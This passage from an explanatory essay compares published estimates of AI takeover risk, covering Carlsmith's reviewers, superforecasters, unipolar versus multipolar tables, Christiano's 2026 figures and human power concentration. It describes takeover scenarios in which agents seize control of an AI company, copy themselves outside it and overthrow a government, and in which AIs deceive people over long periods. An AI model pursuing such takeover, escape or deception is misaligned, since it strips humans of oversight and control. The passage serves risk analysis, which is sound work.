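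Only three reviewers made competition among AIs or the number of actors a main point about how the danger would unfold, and they didn't agree on whether these factors raise or lower the risk. Aschenbrenner expected people to correct misaligned systems fairly easily, partly because many parties would hold power and other AIs would help. He made exceptions for a sudden runaway by one system (a high d) and for long-lasting deception by many at once (a high r). His later prediction that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage makes the first exception harder to dismiss. Levinstein wanted Carlsmith to say more about the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AIs. Lifland thought Carlsmith's report underrated the problems that many actors cause.

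Lifland objected partly to the form of the argument. Listing conditions that must all hold for a catastrophe makes safety look like the default, since the failure of any one condition is enough to prevent it. He would rather ask what it takes to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. This is a demanding standard when there are many developers, because people have to stop every serious attempt, including those by systems nobody has built yet.

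In 2023 the company Good Judgment put Carlsmith's questions to superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, some of whom were also AI experts. Their median for disempowerment was 5 percent, compared with Carlsmith's 40 percent. Their overall estimate was 1 percent, but multiplying their medians for the six conditions gives only 0.2 percent. That gap is a reason for caution about any estimate built from several parts, including the three-case sum. People find it hard to imagine that all the earlier steps have happened, and they may hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100 percent.

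### An estimate that depends on what countries attempt

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* is unusual in giving separate odds for unipolar and multipolar futures. Its author assumes that somebody will eventually build superintelligence, and divides the possibilities by what the leading project tries to achieve:

| The leading project attempts | Chance of the attempt | Chance that it ends in catastrophe | Contribution to the total |
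|---|---|---|---|
| **Dominance by one nation** | 2/3 | 3/4 | 50% |
| **A world in which no nation dominates** | 1/3 | 1/4 | 8% |

The total chance of catastrophe is about 58 percent. That leaves 17 percent for a world with one dominant nation and 25 percent for a world without one. Reversing the chances of the two attempts would lower the total to 42 percent.

These figures mostly reflect the danger of racing and have little bearing on whether one AI would stop another. "Multipolar" here describes the governments, not the AIs, and the multipolar outcomes include a single superintelligence that all the nuclear powers build together in one data centre complex. The author expects a bid for dominance to be more dangerous because the project would neglect safety and might misuse what it built. The figures also cover catastrophes other than an AI takeover, although the author considers a takeover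 during the rivalry between nations the most likely outcome.

### Christiano's warnings

Several higher estimates appeared in November 2026, when Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a series of lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano began by announcing a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. This is close to the definition of takeover used so far.

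He gave several numbers around that time, and they answer different questions:

| Estimate | What it is for | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| **About 10%** | A takeover within one year | No special condition reported |
| **1 in 3** | Superintelligence *able* to overthrow the government within one year | Nobody slows down |
| **Near 50%** | A takeover within three years | AI companies take no proactive steps |

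The 10 percent figure comes from Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, and the 1 in 3 figure from Patel (2026), the podcast interview page *Paul Christiano*. The three-year figure comes from EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, similarly summarises Christiano's view as a 50 percent chance of disaster if people press ahead as fast as they can.

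The one-year figures suggest that Christiano thinks an AI able to overthrow the government would do so within that year a bit less than a third of the time (10 ÷ 33). This is a rough reading, because the two figures may not share the same assumptions. The estimates also imply that the risk grows over time. A constant risk of 10 percent a year would produce a total risk of 27 percent over three years. To reach 50 percent over three years, the risk in each of the second and third years would have to be about 25 percent.

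Most takeover risk seems to come from cases where one system dominates. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes Christiano's scenario, in which a swarm of agents inside one AI company gains control of the company and copies itself outside it. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the American government. If the copies share a goal, they count as one actor. Rival companies would help prevent this only if their own AIs were nearly as capable at the time and were not part of the same problem.

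Other actors enter the argument mainly as a reason why people might be unable to stop. Christiano told Patel that China could steal the leading companies' AI during an intelligence explosion. The companies could then no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. He wants them to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets. In the sum, a theft would lower the chance that one system is dominant, but it would also create another place where a takeover attempt could start and leave less time to make any system safe.

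In *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) go further, saying that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. This assumes that somebody builds it, so it can't be compared directly with a forecast for a particular year. They also quote two figures from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. He offered a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years as a reasonable number to give governments, and in April 2024 he put the risk of "the existential threat" at more than 50 percent. Extinction is a narrower outcome than a takeover, since AIs could rule over people who survived.

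None of these estimates includes a separate figure for a world with many rival AIs. Someone who learned that five developers would remain about equally advanced couldn't tell from the overall estimate alone how much to adjust it.

### Losing control without an AI takeover

The three-case sum also misses some ways people could lose control. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of human influence that requires no coordinated attempt to seize power, so there is no probability of an attempt to multiply by a chance of success. This risk would be just as large if every takeover attempt were certain to fail, and it might be larger if more companies were competing to replace human workers.

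A small group of people could also take control by using AI that obeys them. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post from the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people will control the future at about 23 percent. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people in charge of it intend, so it excludes every scenario in which a misaligned AI could take over.

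Rivals matter here too, but most of them are human institutions. More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a government account for only about 8 percentage points, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and stop it.

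The 23 percent covers only worlds where people solve alignment, so it can't be compared directly with an estimate of takeover risk across all worlds. Suppose superintelligence arrives this century and there is a 60 percent chance that people solve alignment. The overall chance that they solve it and a small group takes control is then about 14 percent (0.6 × 23). If misaligned AIs make one takeover attempt in each of the remaining worlds, the overall chance of an AI takeover is 9 percent on Omar's figures and 30 percent on Ruth's, so Omar should worry more about people with obedient AI, while Ruth should worry more about misaligned AIs.
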